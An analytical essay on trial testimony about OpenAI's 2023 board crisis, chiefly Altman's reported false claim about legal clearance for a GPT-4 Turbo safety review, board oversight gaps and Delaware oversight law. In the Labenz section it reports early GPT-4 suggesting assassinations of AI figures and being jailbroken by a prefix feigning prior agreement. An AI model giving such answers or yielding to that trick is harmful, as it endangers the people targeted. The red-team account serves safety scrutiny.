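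*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports Murati's recorded testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not have to go through the DSB. She then spoke to Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel, and confirmed that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She sent the model through the DSB anyway, to be safe.

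A lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been "telling the truth when he made that statement to you". Murati answered, "No."

She was in a good position to notice the problem because the DSB fell within both parts of her job. According to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*, a Romanian summary of a Forbes report, she oversaw OpenAI's engineering, research, product and safety teams and was its main contact for the Microsoft partnership.

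Peters does not name the model, but it was almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the DSB, and OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy called this "the Turbo matter" when she questioned Sutskever. Nobody has published the date of the conversation. OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, and the outside directors had the memo before they fired Altman on 17 November, so Altman probably spoke to Murati that summer or autumn.

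Most of the testimony reporters quoted from Murati was about how Altman ran the company. She said her criticism was "completely management related", and that she had wanted him to "lead with clarity, and not undermine my ability to do my job". The DSB episode was one example. When lawyers asked whether, by autumn 2023, she thought Altman was candid, truthful and honest with her, she replied, "Not always" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, 2026). She did not say in these remarks that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous.

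Khaleej Times reported that Murati also wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors to justify his removal more fully. She said the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said OpenAI would probably have disintegrated without his return, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report.

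She supported Altman's return because she was worried about whether the company would survive, so her support doesn't contradict her testimony that he misled her. According to Antena 3, she also testified that after he returned, Altman kept putting off important decisions and telling people what he thought they wanted to hear.

Murati now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a rival AI company, so she might gain from damaging Altman's reputation. But she made the same complaint to Sutskever in 2023, when she was still one of OpenAI's most senior executives.

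### Could Altman have misunderstood the lawyers?

Murati heard both Altman's account and Kwon's, so her testimony is good evidence that they differed. It is weaker evidence of what Kwon had originally told Altman, because nothing indicates that she was present when they spoke. It is weaker still as evidence of what Altman believed, since the lawyer asked about her understanding and "misalignment" is a milder word than "lying".

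This could have been an honest misunderstanding. Lawyers often give conditional answers, and the DSB's rules may have been unclear about updated versions of models it had already approved. Kwon might have said that the rules did not obviously require a review, and Altman might have remembered this as advice that no review was needed. Kwon could then have truthfully told Murati that he had never said a review was unnecessary. Even thezvi, who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, wrote that the decision to skip the panel was "not crazy", but he objected to what he saw as a lie about the lawyers' advice.

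Altman may also have talked to a different lawyer. Murati said he cited the legal department, and Kwon is the only person we know she checked with. Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) describes Kwon as the company's legal director at the time, but when Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure of that, Sutskever did not remember Kwon's title. If somebody else was running the department by then, Kwon's account would not establish what the department had advised. But Eddy's question is not evidence of that, and she did not pursue it in the public part of the deposition.

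The case for a misunderstanding is weaker if Keach Hagey's Wall Street Journal account is right. As thezvi relays it, the head lawyer said he had not told Altman that GPT-4 Turbo could skip the review. That denial is more definite than Murati's "misalignment". Hagey's account of the GPT-4 approvals would also mean that Altman made two wrong statements about the DSB within about a year, each of which made further questions about a review seem unnecessary. A chief executive who paid little attention to the panel could make both mistakes, but two such errors are more suspicious than one.

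Altman's claim may also have been something between a lie and a misunderstanding. If Murati is right that he told people what he thought they wanted to hear, he may have had only a vague idea of the legal advice and turned it into a firm answer because that was convenient. He would then have been careless about the truth without setting out to deceive her. This explanation seems to me to fit her testimony best, although it relies on her description of his character.

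### What Altman, Kwon and OpenAI have said

Kwon could settle much of this because he knows what he told Altman. He still works at OpenAI, now as chief strategy officer. His only reported response is the denial in Hagey's account. Windows Central wrote that OpenAI's lead counsel "refuted the allegations", which could sound as if he was defending Altman. In thezvi's clearer summary, the lawyer denied giving the advice that Altman attributed to the legal department.

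In the reported parts of his testimony, Altman does not answer the specific allegation. Musk's lawyers cited Murati when they cross-examined him, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Bloomberg Government reported that when Steven Molo said people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that." Its account does not mention GPT-4 Turbo. Altman's general regret about "misunderstandings" could cover this episode, but he did not say that it did.

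OpenAI's lawyers came closer to a defence when they questioned Sutskever in 2025. Eddy's questions suggest a possible argument that the review took place and Altman never tried to stop it. If that is true, he was not trying to avoid the DSB, though he might still have misreported the legal advice.

### How the story reached the directors

The outside directors got the story from Sutskever's memo, and Sutskever got it from Murati. He testified that he "fully believed" the information she gave him. He also thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, which would have given her a chance to correct it.

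*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Murati herself expressed doubts about Altman's leadership to directors, but not whether she told them about GPT-4 Turbo. The complaints that thezvi lists are mostly about management, such as Brockman, who reported to her, going around her to Altman when they disagreed. By the same account, Altman responded to her complaints by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If this is true, one of the directors' best sources on the DSB was under pressure not to talk to them.

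Murati demanded a justification from the directors even though they had relied heavily on her. She may have meant her complaints about Altman as criticism of his management, not as grounds for firing him. According to thezvi, the directors did not tell her why they had fired Altman, even when they asked her to replace him, and they said little in public partly to protect her.

Sutskever's memo certainly relied on Murati, and Hagey's account probably did too, at least in part, so these and Murati's testimony are not three independent sources. The screenshots, however, are evidence beyond her memory. Windows Central reported that in one of them, purportedly from Murati's Slack channel, Altman indicated that the legal team had said no review was needed. If that description is correct, he made the claim in writing and OpenAI could check the original. In the public part of Sutskever's deposition,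 Eddy challenged how much Sutskever knew but not whether the screenshots were genuine. Altman therefore probably made the claim, but it is much less certain what Kwon or another lawyer had told him.

### Why this was not the India test

Some trial coverage, including Business Insider's report of McCauley's testimony, combines this episode with Microsoft's test in India. TechCrunch, however, called the deployment of GPT-4 in India one of the red flags that led to the firing, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also names GPT-4. Thezvi lists the India test and the GPT-4 Turbo claim separately.

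| | India test | GPT-4 Turbo claim |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2022 | 2023, probably summer or autumn |
| Model | An early GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Complaint about Altman | He did not tell the directors about the breach | He told Murati something untrue about legal advice |
| DSB review before release | No | Yes, according to Murati |
| How directors heard | An employee told McCauley | Sutskever's memo |

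There is strong evidence that these were two separate incidents, about a year apart and involving different people. Microsoft could have also tested GPT-4 Turbo in India, but no other account describes such a test. McCauley may have mentioned both incidents in quick succession, or she may have confused them herself.

The combined story is worse than either real one because it implies that Altman's false claim about a review let an unreviewed model reach the public in India. On the better evidence, nobody has shown that he said anything false about India, and the model he did make a false claim about went through the DSB.

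The Decoder made a different error, reporting that Altman gave incorrect information to the board during the GPT-4 Turbo launch. According to both the memo and Murati's testimony, he gave it to Murati. The mistake is understandable because the dispute involves two bodies called boards, but it makes a statement to an executive look like a false statement to the directors. Reports also disagree about whom Murati accused of "creating chaos." Khaleej Times reported that she meant Altman, while Bloomberg Government said she meant Musk. Altman is much more likely, since Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, the year Murati joined the company.

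### A review that depended on one executive

Murati's testimony is the main evidence that the DSB reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. Thezvi, writing a year before the jury heard that testimony, seems to have assumed that OpenAI skipped the DSB review. Murati is the better source because she testified under oath that she arranged the review herself. Neither company has published what the DSB examined or how long it took, so her testimony shows that the review happened but not that it was thorough.

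The safeguard worked only because Murati asked the lawyers herself. Most executives do not do that when their boss tells them the lawyers have cleared something. Because she ran the safety teams and the Microsoft relationship, she could also make sure the review went ahead. A more junior employee with the same doubts might not have been able to.

She also did not need to prove that the rules required a review, because she sent the model to the DSB as a precaution. The episode therefore does not establish whether GPT-4 Turbo was exempt. Even if it was, Altman could have been wrong about what the lawyers had said.

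If Murati had simply believed Altman, she might have told the directors in good faith that the lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo. They would have had less reason to doubt the claim from her than from Altman.

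## Whether the board could have found out for itself

The outside directors heard about ChatGPT from Twitter, about the India test from an employee after a meeting, and about GPT-4 Turbo from a colleague's memo. Each time, they found out by luck or because someone chose to tell them. Their critics reply that directors are supposed to ask about such things.

The criticism is strong. A board that can dismiss its chief executive can also order him to send it the DSB's decisions every month, or to tell it a week before any new product reaches the public. Neither order would have taken OpenAI much work to follow. Toner was complaining about Altman when she testified that she was used to the board not being well informed. But by the time ChatGPT came out, she had put up with this for about a year, and McCauley had been a director for four. If directors rarely ask for more information, their chief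 executive may well conclude that they are satisfied with what they get.

### The tester who went to a director

The evidence most awkward for the directors comes from Nathan Labenz, who sympathised with them. *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), which he wrote in the days after the firing, before Altman's return was settled, describes how he tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in 2022 and took his worries to a member of the board. He told the story at greater length on his own podcast, and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, played much of that recording on its podcast in December 2023.

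Labenz led AI research at Waymark, a small company that makes video advertisements with AI. In August 2022 OpenAI gave Waymark, one of its customers, early access to the model that became GPT-4. The model astonished Labenz, and he asked OpenAI whether it had a safety review he could join. OpenAI put him on its red team, a group of outsiders who try to make a model misbehave before release. By his count the group had about 30 members, only half of whom did much, and most had little skill at getting good answers from a language model. He worked on the red team 80 hours a week for two months, unpaid.

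The first version Labenz tested had learned from people's ratings of its answers, which rewarded it only for satisfying the user, so it tried to satisfy anybody, whatever they wanted. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some. OpenAI later supplied a version that the company expected to refuse dangerous requests. This version refused when Labenz simply asked how to kill as many people as possible, but it answered when he added a few words written as if it had already agreed to help. OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the problem.

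He nevertheless told OpenAI that he supported GPT-4's release, because he thought the model was too weak to do catastrophic harm, but he worried about its successors. He asked whether GPT-4 had to meet any set conditions before release, and what OpenAI would do if it could not control a stronger model. The staff said they had a plan but could not discuss it. Friends who knew the AI safety field advised him to talk to OpenAI's board, because they thought some of its members would take him seriously.

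The director Labenz reached, apparently in October 2022, had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was good, but had never used it. Labenz remembers the director saying, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to." By then Labenz had been using the model for two months as a customer. He urged the director to try it and to find out whether OpenAI's safety controls were keeping up with what its models could do. The director thanked him and promised to look into it.

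Soon afterwards the staff running the red team called him to a video meeting. They had heard from another tester that he was talking to people outside the company, and they ended his access. The director then wrote to him that the team said he had been "guilty of indiscretions", and that the matter would now stay inside OpenAI. The director also assured him that efforts to make sure the company was working safely were continuing.

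### What his story is worth

The director in this account did ask questions, but asked the people Labenz was complaining about and seems to have accepted their opinion of him. OpenAI already had his written reports. A director could have read them, or tried one of his prompts, without first deciding whether he was trustworthy.

His story also shows how little a demonstration tells a board. The presenter picks the examples, so the audience usually learns what the model does well. The red team was collecting examples of what it did badly. Altman had not hidden GPT-4 from the directors, who had seen it that summer, but a director who had only watched a demonstration would not have known how easily the safety version failed.

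OpenAI had an ordinary reason to remove Labenz, who had described an unreleased model's abilities to several people outside the company. Most companies would end a tester's access for that, however good his motives. The timing still looks bad, because OpenAI removed him soon after he went to a director, and the explanation it gave her discouraged her from talking to him again.

We have only his account. He kept everyone in it anonymous, so the people he describes have had little reason to contradict him, and he admits that his memory of the director's words may have changed through retelling. He had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which featured Waymark on its website, but he also had a grievance because it had cut him off. The demonstration is consistent with Toner's later testimony that the board saw GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. He spoke to only one of the nine directors, and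 others may have used the model. His essay once refers to the director as "her". If that is not a slip, she was Toner, McCauley or Zilis, all of whom have since complained that the board was told too little.

Labenz answers the question in his title with "I don't think so". He told the podcast that, at most, his warning may have planted a seed. OpenAI later reassured him by launching ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards than he had seen, and by making safety commitments in 2023. But he complained that one of his test prompts, which told GPT-4 to trick someone into giving up personal information, worked on every version until GPT-4 Turbo, which refused only the most blatant form of it. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, cautioned listeners that nearly everyone involved in the firing denied that it was about a specific safety disagreement.

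Labenz thought a director of OpenAI who did not bother to try GPT-4 had only herself to blame for her ignorance. He also thought the board might reasonably see Altman as less than candid if he had failed to make clear how important the model was, but he doubted that Altman had told outright lies.

### What the outside directors had to work with

An outside director's job is part-time, and this one came with unusually heavy responsibilities. Public information about the board's resources is patchy.

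| Resource | What is known for 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|
| Meetings | The board met periodically. Sutskever could not say when, and the frequency is not public. |
| Written updates | Altman sometimes emailed the directors between meetings. |
| Pay | Little or none, and no shares in OpenAI, according to Labenz. |
| Legal advice | The directors had lawyers by autumn 2023. |
| Staff or budget of their own | Unknown. |
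| Safety committee | Probably none. OpenAI's later board pointed to a new one in May 2024. |
| A named contact on the DSB | Unknown. |
| The DSB's minutes | Toner obtained records when she asked for them. Whether the directors had a right to them is unknown. |

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog about AI, quotes part of an email from Altman to the directors that became public through the trial. In the email, dated 1 October 2022, Altman said OpenAI wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He wanted to release it soon, before the rival company Stability "or someone else does", and thought this would make it harder for new competitors to raise money. He said the board would discuss the subject further at its next meeting.

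So two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman told the directors about a release he was planning and his commercial reasons for it. This weakens any suggestion that he never told the board about products in advance. The directors also had an obvious chance to ask what else OpenAI expected to release that winter, and whether hurting competitors' fundraising was a good reason for a charity to release a model. They may have asked both questions at the meeting. In Altman's favour, the email suggests that he told the board what he considered strategy and left out what he considered product detail, though the directors had no say in how he divided the two.

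The outside directors also had little contact with the people who built the models. Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, testified that he had not spoken to Toner or McCauley often in 2023 before they discussed Altman's management. He saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met. He believed Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time. Both women attended some meetings in person, but not all. Asked how familiar they were with OpenAI's operations, he said they seemed to have "some familiarity" but that it was hard for him to judge.

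Sarah Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, was asking these questions to make the directors look remote. Sutskever's lawyer objected that where they lived had nothing to do with the case. Many good directors live in another city and visit the office only for meetings. At most companies this works because someone else gives the board information on a schedule. An audit committee, for example, hears from outside accountants whether or not the chief executive thinks the accounts are worth raising. The outside directors seem to have had no equivalent for safety, so to learn how a review had gone, they had to think to ask.

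The OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invested in other companies, shows how far the directors could get by asking questions. They were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the fund, which *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* puts at $175 million. Toner complained, as quoted in *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024), that he had kept presenting himself as an independent director without a stake in OpenAI. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. Many nonprofits require directors to declare their outside interests in writing every year, and such a form should have revealed his ownership if he had filled it in properly. But the board discussed conflicts of interest at length, so it had not simply forgotten to ask, and directors are not negligent for believing a colleague who repeatedly says he has no financial interest.

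### The attempt at reform in 2023

The former directors' first answer to the criticism is that they did ask. By Zilis's account, they complained after ChatGPT's launch, and Toner checked the DSB's records. Toner also said the board was already trying to improve its processes before the autumn of 2023, but she did not describe the changes it wanted, so it is hard to judge whether those changes would have included regular reports on safety reviews.

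Reform probably became harder as the year went on, because the outside directors lost their majority when Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd left and could no longer pass a reporting rule without an executive's support. The directors also disagreed for months about who should fill the empty seats. The outside directors' best chance to change the rules therefore came just after the ChatGPT launch, when they had the votes and, if Zilis is right, had just complained. They may have had good reasons for not acting then. Perhaps the complaint produced promises that seemed adequate, or some of them thought the company was doing well enough to be left alone.

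The directors can also argue that better reporting would not have helped much if they could not believe the reports. TechCrunch reported McCauley's worry that Altman was not forthcoming enough for OpenAI's unusual structure to function. It also reported that Altman lied to another director by claiming that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. The directors could check that claim by asking McCauley, but they had no such easy way to check what Altman told them about a review at Microsoft.

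The directors could not easily go around Altman to the staff either. The two executives who spoke to them in October 2023 had not felt comfortable doing so before. Murati had good reason to keep quiet until then, if the account of Altman bringing the head of human resources to his meetings with her is right. A year earlier, Labenz had gone to a director and OpenAI then removed him, which would have discouraged any other testers who heard about it. A director who had asked around the office in 2022 might have heard nothing useful. Still, McCauley learned of the India test because an employee brought it up unprompted, so at least one person was willing to talk. Regular private meetings with the safety staff might have produced more such conversations.

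### Why the directors moved quickly

Toner testified that the process that led to the firing began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman. The four directors then decided within weeks, and in secret, because they expected Altman to work against them once he knew. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that they did not hear from Altman or Brockman first, and did not pull their personnel files.

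The secrecy was reasonable up to a point, since according to Toner, Altman had already tried to push her off the board. A request for personnel files would have gone to the human resources department, whose head had reportedly sat in on Altman's meetings with Murati. The three outside directors could also act only with Sutskever's support, and they had to worry that he might change his mind, as he did within days.

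But this reasoning applies only before the vote. Once the four directors had signed their decision on 16 November, they could have put Altman on leave, appointed Murati temporarily and announced an outside inquiry. Boards often do this when they suspect an executive of misconduct. It would have kept him away from the evidence while an investigator heard his answer, and the directors would not have had to defend a final decision immediately. It might still have failed, since staff could have threatened to leave over a suspension too, but it would have addressed WilmerHale's main criticisms of the process.

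Altman testified that the news completely shocked him and that he warned the directors that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos. According to Lopatto, he said he told them, "If this is the decision, this is a terrible way to execute it", and that they answered that it was too late to stop. He was hardly a neutral judge of the plan, but the announcement did cause chaos.

### A case the directors could not show

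The board got its best evidence by promising confidentiality, or at least by acting as though it had. The screenshots came mostly from Murati, and anyone at OpenAI who saw them could have guessed who had taken them. So the directors could not easily publish them, show them to employees, or give them to Microsoft. Even Shear, whom the directors chose as interim chief executive, had to demand proof.

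Murati, his predecessor, had held the job for two days. She had supplied much of the evidence, so hiding it from her protected nobody, yet the directors reportedly did not tell her why they had fired Altman. She then joined the other executives in demanding an explanation. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting the executives threatened to quit together unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes. According to Lopatto's report of Murati's testimony, the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and was not transparent about the decision. Her criticism carries more weight than most because she agreed with many of the directors' complaints about Altman.

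Other people supplied explanations while the directors said little. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." The Mendocino Voice, which covered her deposition, does not say whether she knew this first-hand, and it sounds as if she did not. The directors' own remarks did not help. Sutskever recalled executives warning at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. She may have had a defensible point about a nonprofit's priorities, but to staff who had heard no evidence against Altman it must have sounded as though the board cared little whether the company survived.

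The directors also seem to have misjudged the staff before they acted. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. After the firing, the board discussed merging OpenAI with its rival Anthropic and having Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, run OpenAI. Toner called this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". It may have been by then, but OpenAI's employees seem very unlikely to have accepted it without first hearing why Altman had gone.

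Confidentiality explains only part of the board's silence. Several examples Toner later gave in public did not come from Murati. The directors knew firsthand that they had found out about ChatGPT on Twitter and that Altman had not told them he owned the Startup Fund. If Hagey's account is right, Toner had also checked Altman's statement about the GPT-4 approvals against the records herself. The board could have told the staff all of this on 17 November without exposing an informant. Employees could then have debated specific claims, and Altman could have answered them.

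Fear of lawsuits may explain the rest. Directors who publicly accuse someone of lying can expect a legal threat, and Toner later said that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her, which she considered an "intimidation" tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Some trial witnesses blamed the board's own lawyers, testifying that the directors had followed bad legal advice in firing Altman, but the experts consulted for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. They have a point, since lawyers can advise a board to say little but cannot stop it from preparing an explanation for its own executives.

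Labenz was confident that the directors had real reasons, but could not understand how they expected to act without explaining them. He thought they had hurt the cause of AI safety, because they had used their one emergency power and Altman was about to come back stronger than before. Zilis, who had left the board by then, testified that she was most troubled that the firm hired to investigate the firing had, in her view, not told the public what really happened. By that stage OpenAI's new board controlled what was made public, so the former directors are not entirely to blame. But their silence in November had left that board free to give the first full explanation.

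### Misled or badly organised

The board's arrangements seem to explain the ChatGPT episode better than deception does. A rule requiring notice of public releases would probably have ensured that the board was told, whatever Altman's reasons for silence. The same applies to the director who had not tried GPT-4, since OpenAI had apparently not refused her access and nothing Altman said prevented her from asking for it.

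Weak arrangements explain the approvals less well. If Hagey's account is accurate, the directors received a false answer about a safety review, which could mislead even a diligent board. Toner did catch the error, which suggests that the records were good enough to correct Altman when somebody checked. But she had to suspect something first, and part-time directors cannot request the paperwork behind every statement they hear. If the directors had automatically received the DSB's decisions, they could easily have spotted the false statement, and Altman would have been much less likely to make it, whether carelessly or on purpose.

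Responsibility for the board not knowing about the India test is harder to assign. A regular report from the DSB would have revealed the test only if the panel's members had known about it and included it, but Microsoft had gone ahead without them. An employee knew about the test, but the board had no formal way to receive that information. If Altman also knew, then both he and the arrangements failed, because he could have told the directors at the meeting.

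The board's ignorance is poor evidence of deceit, because a board with such weak arrangements for getting information would have missed a great deal under an honest chief executive too. Those arrangements do not excuse a false statement to the directors. The three outsiders also shared responsibility for them with Altman. He was a director with the same duty to the nonprofit, and he was better placed than any of the three to know how much the board was not seeing.

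## How a board can check safety information that management controls

OpenAI could easily have made better arrangements, but no single rule would have covered all four incidents, because something different went wrong in each. With ChatGPT, nobody told the outside directors about the launch. With the GPT-4 approvals, Altman reportedly gave them the wrong status for two of three features. With the India test, nobody at the board meeting disclosed that the test had breached the review rule. With GPT-4 Turbo, by Murati's account, Altman claimed a legal exemption that did not match what Jason Kwon told her.

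Any board that relies on managers for information can run into these problems. Each problem has a remedy that suits it best, but all the remedies have weak points.

| What went wrong | Incident | Remedy | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreported event | ChatGPT | A duty to tell directors before each release | Management decides what counts as a release |
| Misreported status | GPT-4 approvals | Sight of the review panel's own records | Directors must know which records to open |
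| Undisclosed breach | India test | A way for staff to reach directors without going through management | Staff may be afraid to use it |
| Wrongly claimed exemption | GPT-4 Turbo | Direct access to the reviewers and lawyers | The reviewers may never hear of the model |

A duty to notify the board of upcoming launches is the easiest to follow. Launch dates are plain facts, so an executive who must send directors a list of next month's releases has little room to distort it. It is harder to decide what to list. OpenAI regarded ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, so a rule covering only "major" launches would probably have missed it. A better rule would require notice whenever people outside the company first get access to a model or a new way to use it. This would produce many dull notices, so each should be only a line or two long, or part-time directors will stop reading them.

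To check the GPT-4 approvals, the directors needed the DSB's own records, sent to them as the panel made each decision. OpenAI and Microsoft ran the DSB together, so Microsoft presumably had the same information, and an executive at one company can't easily alter records that another company also has. The records would have shown what the DSB decided, but not whether it had examined a feature carefully.

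To report something like the India test, staff need a named director, or a lawyer who works for the board, whom they can contact without telling their manager. They also need to believe that doing so is safe. The Decoder reported in 2024 that OpenAI had used contracts that stopped former employees from criticising it. Altman said he had not known about the clauses, although he had signed contracts that allowed them, and OpenAI began removing them. It is unclear whether the clauses would have covered speaking privately to a director, but a cautious person would have stayed silent. People who have just left a company are often its best informed critics, so the board probably missed some information as a result.

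A false exemption is the hardest to find because a model that skips the DSB has no file there, so a director could read every file the panel kept without noticing anything wrong. She would have to ask the reviewers which models they had expected to see but hadn't, or ask the lawyers what they had advised, as Murati did when she went to Kwon. The company could make this check routine by requiring the lawyer who grants an exemption to put it in writing and send the directors a copy.

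### Checking the list and checking for gaps

An accuracy check tests whether what the directors heard is true, and a completeness check tests whether they heard everything they should have. Directors can check accuracy with fairly little effort by opening a few records at random.

Keach Hagey reported that two of the three claimed approvals for GPT-4 features were false. A director who checks the file for one of those features at random has a two-in-three chance of finding a false claim, and if she checks two files she is certain to find one. She only has to read whether the panel approved the feature, so she can do this without suspecting Altman or having technical knowledge.

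Longer lists take more work to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that management tells the board that ten releases all went through safety review, but two of them did not. The director opens three of the files at random. The chance that the first is in order is 8 in 10. If it is, the chance for the second is 7 in 9, and if both are, the chance for the third is 6 in 8. Multiplying these gives about a 47 per cent chance that she sees nothing wrong, so she has about a 53 per cent chance of finding at least one skipped review.

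| Files opened, out of ten | Chance of finding at least one of the two skipped reviews |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 7 | 93% |
| 9 | 100% |

The director can improve on a 53 per cent chance by repeating the check every quarter. If two reviews in every ten are missing each quarter and she opens three files each time, the chance that she finds nothing in a whole year is about 5 per cent. An executive who knows this has a good reason to get the list right. The calculation applies only if the director, not management, chooses the files.

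None of this helps with a release that is not on the list. If the company made twelve releases and told the board about ten, the director could find all ten files in perfect order and still know nothing about the other two. The India test and ChatGPT were both omissions of this kind.

To find gaps in management's list, the directors need a second list from people who have not seen it. Suppose the engineers who run OpenAI's servers list, from their own records, eight models that people outside the company used that year. Six are also among the ten on management's list, so the board knows of twelve releases. It can also estimate how many releases are missing from both lists. The engineers listed six of management's ten, or 60 per cent. If they listed the same share of all releases, their eight would be 60 per cent of about thirteen, and roughly one is missing from both. Ecologists estimate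 the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, but they rarely are. A quiet test at a partner company is easy for everyone to forget, so the estimate of the number of gaps is probably too low. In 2022 OpenAI's engineers might not have known what Microsoft was running on its own servers either. Microsoft's list of its own deployments would have been the obvious one to compare, and the DSB was well placed to ask for it.

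### What Delaware law asks of directors

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers and employees. Under this rule, an outside director who believed Altman's assurances about the DSB was protected. But because the protection depends on good faith, it doesn't cover a director who has reason to think a report is false. After Toner found that the DSB's records did not match what Altman had said, she would have been on weaker legal ground if she had accepted his next assurance without checking it.

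Section 220(d) lets a director examine the corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, she can go to the Delaware Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that her purpose is improper. So the outside directors did not need Altman's permission to see the nonprofit's records. It is less clear whether this right covered the DSB's files, because they may have belonged to the for-profit subsidiary or partly to Microsoft. Like the random sample, the right is most useful to a director who already knows that a record exists.

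These provisions give directors powers, but court judgments also impose a duty of oversight. In the Caremark case of 1996, which concerned a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals, the Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith attempt to ensure that the company has a system for getting important information to the board. It also said that a shareholder would find it very hard to win a claim that directors had breached this duty. Directors are liable only if they failed to set up any system, or set one up and then consciously ignored it.

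Two later decisions made the duty more demanding where a company's main risk is to people's lives. Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak that was linked to the ice cream maker Blue Bell and killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it, even though managers had been receiving bad test results for years. The company answered that it had followed food regulations and its managers reported to the board on operations. Delaware's Supreme Court let the claim go ahead, reasoning that reports made at managers' discretion are not a board-level system and that food safety is central to a company that makes only ice cream.

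The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors heard about it mostly when the chief executive chose to raise it. The court let the main claim against the directors proceed, and the case settled for $237.5 million. Neither case went to trial. The judges assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true and considered whether they would amount to a breach of duty.

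The resemblance to OpenAI in 2022 is close. OpenAI's purpose was to make advanced AI safely, but its board probably had no safety committee and seems to have heard about safety reviews mostly when Altman raised them or a director asked. Altman may also have had a legal duty of oversight. In January 2023 the Court of Chancery held, in a case about McDonald's, that senior officers owe this duty as directors do, and that it includes reporting warning signs to the board. A chief executive can therefore breach the duty by staying silent, even if he answers every question truthfully, but only if he acts in bad faith, as is also the case for directors.

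A court would have had more trouble applying these cases to OpenAI than the resemblance suggests, mainly because the oversight cases are mostly about breaking the law. Blue Bell and Boeing worked under detailed safety regulations, whereas the DSB was a voluntary arrangement between two companies. The Court of Chancery has been reluctant to extend Caremark to risks that no law governs, and in 2022 it dismissed a claim against the directors of the software company SolarWinds over a large cyberattack partly for that reason. OpenAI's nonprofit form would not have been the obstacle. Delaware's statute covers nonprofits without shareholders and does not exempt them from either of the two sections above. In Oberly v. Kirby (1991), the state's Supreme Court judged the directors of a charitable foundation by corporate standards, adding that they have a special duty to advance its charitable goals.

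Shareholders brought the ice cream and aircraft cases, but a nonprofit has no shareholders. The state attorney general can act for the charity, but has many charities to watch and little way of learning that one of them has poor reporting lines. The judgments are therefore useful mainly as a description of good practice, since the 2023 board had little reason to fear a similar suit.

### David Schizer's testimony

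David Schizer, a former Columbia Law School dean, testified for Musk about good practice rather than statutes. Piedmont Exedra reported that he had spent three years running a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees. He had never testified as an expert before, and he estimated that Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000.

In the most relevant part of Schizer's testimony, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission. Murati's testimony, which the jury had seen the day before, contradicted the first part of the assumption, since she said she sent the model to the DSB anyway. Schizer's opinion still applies to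 the second part, because a false statement about a review makes the board's information less reliable whether or not the review takes place.

Randall Jackson, a lawyer for Microsoft, attacked Schizer for knowing nothing about AI technology. Schizer replied that he did not need to know about AI to judge a nonprofit board's responsibilities. I think he was right about the kind of check the outside directors had neglected, because a director can find out whether a review happened without understanding the technology. Judging whether the review was any good does require that understanding.

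Schizer made a similar complaint about money. He thought OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value to others in Microsoft's 2023 investment and the 2025 restructuring without adequately evaluating what it got in return. Jackson pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was now worth an estimated $200 billion. Schizer said the nonprofit could have had more if the board had done its job.

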